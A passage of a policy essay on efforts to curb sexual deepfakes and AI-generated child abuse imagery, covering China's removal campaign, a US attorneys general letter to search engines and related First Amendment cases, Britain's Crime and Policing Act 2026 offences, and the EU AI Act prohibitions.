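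Colville took the ChatGPT removals as evidence that the campaign was partly about ideological control. The plan's wording made such removals easy to justify. Its first category allowed a product to be illegal for being unregistered, and its second covered tutorials on illegal products. The plan's examples were forged faces and voices, but a cautious platform could read it as covering any foreign chatbot. Only 346 generative AI services had completed registration by March 2025, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).

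Colville still found it very easy to get fake-nude and face-swapping software in Chinese on Telegram, which people in China can reach only by getting past the country's firewall. The campaign may therefore have deterred people who would only have used an app they came across on WeChat. But it also seems to have hidden lawful uses of a general chatbot from these casual users, without cutting off committed abusers' access to the software.

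### The letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo

In August 2025, the attorneys general of 44 states and three territories wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about sexual deepfakes. They objected to search results that led to the images or to tools for making them.

The attorneys general argued mainly by comparing search results. Someone who searches for how to build a bomb generally gets government pages, encyclopedia entries and responsible scientific articles, and someone who searches for ways to commit suicide gets helpline numbers and links to treatment. But people who searched for sexual deepfakes, or for how to make them, got direct links to apps and to articles ranking the best ones, with no warning beyond some blurred thumbnails. The attorneys general concluded that search companies can restrict dangerous results when they are "appropriately aware and motivated".

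The comparison shows that the companies have the technical means, though the three kinds of search differ somewhat. A helpline number may save the life of a person looking for suicide methods, because the searcher is also the likely victim. Someone looking for a deepfake app is more likely to hurt another person, but a warning that the images are illegal might still stop a teenager who thinks of them as a prank. Bomb searches are the closer parallel, because the companies show people pages about the subject that contain no usable instructions. They could do the same for deepfakes by ranking news reports and advice for victims above the apps, which would keep the subject searchable.

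The attorneys general cited a report that 98% of fake videos online are sexual deepfakes, and that the ten leading sites dedicated to them had drawn more than 300 million views. These figures show a large audience for the images, but they do not measure how many people make their own or how many of those people found a tool through a search engine, which is the number that changes to search results could affect.

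In the letter, the attorneys general asked each company to describe what it was already doing to demote, restrict or block sexual deepfakes and the tools for making them, and to commit to doing more. They set no deadline and did not prescribe a ranking rule. In *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025), California's attorney general suggested that search companies could filter out links to the tools. He and the others also wrote to payment companies, which can cut off a commercial deepfake service's income.

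None of the three search companies appears to have published a formal reply. Google had already changed its ranking in 2024 to push explicit fakes down in searches for a named person. In September 2025, a few weeks after the letter, it announced that it would use digital fingerprints from StopNCII, a service for victims, to find and remove their images from its results. Microsoft had begun doing this in Bing a year earlier. Google did not present its announcement as a response to the attorneys general. Fingerprints can only identify known images, so this method does not remove guides or apps from search results.

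Yahoo matters less than the letter implies, because it takes most of its search results from Bing. If Google and Microsoft both demoted the tools, the change would affect most American searchers. The attorneys general could check whether this had happened by repeating the searches they described and recording the first page of results. That would be a much more direct test than China's count of removals, but it would not show how many people gave up looking.

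### Why the attorneys general asked instead of ordering

The attorneys general began their letter by saying that they respected the companies' First Amendment rights and were making a request to avoid a conflict with them. They had good reason to be careful, because American courts have tended to treat search rankings as the search company's own speech.

The clearest ruling is *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014). Eight New Yorkers who wrote articles and made videos supporting democracy in China sued Baidu for leaving their work out of its search results in the United States. Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed the case. He compared a search engine's selection and ranking of pages to a newspaper editor's choice of articles, and held that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choices even if it made them for political reasons.

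Under the same reasoning, if Google delisted a deepfake guide, its author could not use the courts to get it restored. But Google could also rely on *Zhang* if a state ordered it to delist the guide. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided how far the First Amendment protects search results.

*Moody v. NetChoice* gives search companies some further support because it treated social media companies' choices about posts as expression. But the Supreme Court sent the cases over the Florida and Texas laws back to lower courts without a final ruling, and left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression. Search falls between these two kinds of feed. An engine orders most pages by how well they match the query, but putting a helpline above everything else is clearly a judgement about what people ought to see.

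A state might have a better chance in court with an order limited to guides that have almost no lawful use, since the court could find that the guides had little or no protection. An order covering all search results for a topic would be much harder to defend, because it would also demote journalism, research and help for victims.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, is a separate obstacle because it generally prevents states from holding a search company liable for the content of other people's pages. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires some platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but that duty applies only to sites built around users' posts and doesn't cover instructions.

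#### When a request becomes an order

Officials can't avoid the First Amendment by phrasing an order as a request. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a state commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors notices listing books it objected to and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about those books. The Supreme Court found that a distributor would reasonably treat the notices as orders.

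The Court applied that principle again in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if that insurer helped. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, would be unconstitutional coercion, but that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to act against it. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion using evidence such as the official's power over the company, the wording of the message and how the company understood it.

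The attorneys general have considerable power over search companies. They can investigate the companies under consumer protection law, and many were already suing Google over competition. They also urged the companies to avoid being "complicit" in the spread of deepfakes. But they accused nobody of breaking a law and mentioned no penalty, so a court would probably regard the letter as persuasion. That same week, the attorney general of California sent a harsher letter to 12 AI companies about chatbots and children, warning that companies whose choices harmed children would face the full extent of the law.

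A person whose guide disappeared from search results would struggle to challenge the letter anyway. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether anyone had been coerced, because the users could not adequately link their alleged harm to particular officials. Platforms had begun restricting such posts on their own. Google and Microsoft had likewise begun acting against sexual deepfakes before receiving the letter, so an author could not easily prove that it caused a later demotion.

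Officials can therefore use requests to influence search results that they could not lawfully control, and a request leaves little for a court to review. This is fairly harmless when the request is public and targets something as indefensible as a guide to abusing a classmate. If officials made the same request privately, nobody outside the companies could judge whether it was a threat.

### Britain's offences for guidance and image generators

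Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. It defined abuse partly by reference to an older law against indecent photographs of children, but left out "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. Most realistic AI-generated images would qualify. The offence therefore covered guidance on photographing real abuse but not guidance on generating images of abuse, although making or possessing such images was already a crime.

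A Home Office factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act (2026) explains why the government wanted to close the gap. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, discovered guides to making such images with AI. Police could not use section 69 against someone who had only the guide.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the offence to guidance about "creating CSA [child sexual abuse] images". The new wording also covers guidance on drawings and other images that don't look like photographs. Scotland gets a similar offence. The maximum sentence for possessing the guidance is three years in prison, according to Parent Zone's *New laws to clamp down on AI-generated sexual abuse*.

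Unlike the American law on bomb-making instructions, the British offence does not require prosecutors to show that the person meant to use or spread the guidance. The accused can avoid conviction by proving that they had a legitimate reason for having it, or that they had not looked at it and had no reason to suspect what it was. Someone who received it without asking also has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A police analyst or charity worker would normally have a good defence, but a journalist or independent researcher might have to persuade a jury.

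Even if the offence removes no guides from the internet, it lets police bring a charge when they find one on a suspect's computer, without first finding any images. It also gives companies that host other people's files a reason to remove guides, because they are protected only if they did not know about a guide and remove it promptly once they learn of it.

#### Image generators

The Act makes it a separate offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is anything made or adapted to create such images or to make creating them easier. The maximum sentence is five years. Offenders have trained ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. It had been legal to possess the altered models, although the images they produced were illegal.

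An ordinary image model is outside the offence because its developer did not make or adapt it for abuse, and the Home Office states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. But the statute defines a "thing" broadly, to include a program, a service or "information in electronic form". That clearly covers model weights. Read literally, it might also cover an electronic guide, since a guide makes the images easier to create. Parliament probably did not intend to include guides, because it dealt with guidance separately and set a lower maximum sentence for it.

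Section 99 of the Act deals with tools that make fake intimate images of adults. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) describes it as an offence aimed at people who provide or distribute the software. Parliament extended the guidance offence only to images of children, so that offence does not cover a written guide to making a sexual deepfake of an adult.

#### Testing

Laws like these can obstruct people trying to prevent the abuse. To find out whether a model can produce illegal images, a tester may have to produce some, which is a crime. According to *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*, in Today's Family Lawyer, this prevented developers from doing safety testing. The Act therefore lets the government authorise organisations such as AI developers and child protection charities to do this work. The government can attach conditions,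 charge fees and withdraw the authorisation. The legal defence for authorised testers can extend to possessing an image generator or guidance.

#### What is in force

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of it takes effect only on dates chosen by ministers. Only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, as *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF, explains. Kingsley Napley had written in May that the Act would take effect on that date. In late August the official text still showed both the extended guidance offence and the image-generator offence as not in force. The older offence of possessing guidance about abusing children continued to apply.

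The testing provisions took effect on 29 June, but they only allow the government to make regulations. No tester can rely on the new defence until the government has written those regulations, both Houses of Parliament have approved them and a minister has authorised the testing organisation. It would make sense to finish these steps before bringing the new offences into force, since testers could also be prosecuted for those.

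### The European Union's prohibitions

The European Union has concentrated on the systems that produce the images. A 2026 amendment to its AI Act adds the generation of nonconsensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the Act's short list of prohibited practices from 2 December 2026. The prohibitions apply to companies and people who put AI systems on the market, bring them into service or use them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

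The amendment does not cover written tutorials because they are not AI systems. Regulators therefore don't have to decide whether a lesson on training image models is a lesson in abuse, and they can focus on services that thousands of people use without technical knowledge. The Act's usual exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to its prohibitions.

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a complete AI system, which includes other parts such as an interface, so a small add-on file of the kind that Civitai used to host might not count as a system until somebody installs it in one. The person who then used it to make illegal images could be breaking national criminal law, but regulators might find it harder to act against the person who shared the file. The British offence avoids this problem by covering any "thing" adapted for the purpose.

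The EU can regulate search results through a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large search engines, including Google and Bing, to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Demoting deepfake tools could be one such step. The European Commission can investigate and fine a company that does too little, whereas the American attorneys general could not do so through a letter alone.

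### What makes narrow rules workable, and how they widen

Rules against instructions for abuse are easier to justify than a general ban on tutorials because few people have a good reason to read the instructions. If a search company hides a guide to faking nude photographs of classmates, almost nobody loses information they could use lawfully. These rules can also spare some victims even if they don't stop every abuser.

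The British offence covers only guidance about creating abuse images, so a general lesson on training an image model stays legal even if an offender could follow it. GitHub's rule on intimate imagery makes a similar distinction. The drawback is that the technique remains public. Such rules can still remove guides to choosing the right tools for abuse and overcoming their safeguards. This most hinders people who could not work these things out from an ordinary course.

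The Chinese campaign shows how quickly a rule can lose this focus when its definition comes from a different law. A ban on tutorials for illegal products expands whenever the government makes another product illegal, even if no one has decided that the additional tutorials are harmful. A better rule would name the abuse, such as impersonating someone without consent, and apply whether or not the tool was registered.

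Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act lets British ministers amend the Online Safety Act 2023 by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". These include fraud, drug dealing and terrorism as well as offences involving sexual imagery. The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, so ministers could use it to make chatbot companies limit explanations that help people commit these crimes. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations but normally could not amend them. The government must report on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it has already put draft regulations before Parliament.

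Companies may also remove more than the law requires. A British host that learns of a suspicious guide can be prosecuted for keeping it but faces little risk for deleting it, so it will tend to delete borderline material such as research on how offenders work. Tencent had a similar reason to interpret the Chinese plan broadly. The CAC may make this worse by publishing large removal totals, which rewards platforms and local officials for the number of removals rather than their accuracy. Regular outside checks of a random sample of removals would show how much lawful material was being deleted.

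Restrictions can also spread by precedent. The attorneys general argued that search companies should restrict results about deepfakes because they already restrict results about bombs and suicide. The argument is persuasive in this case, but a later official could cite deepfakes to justify restricting something less clearly harmful, such as guides to removing a model's safeguards, which safety researchers also need. Search companies could make such an expansion easier to notice by publishing the categories of instructions they demote and their reasons, and by letting the owners of affected pages appeal.
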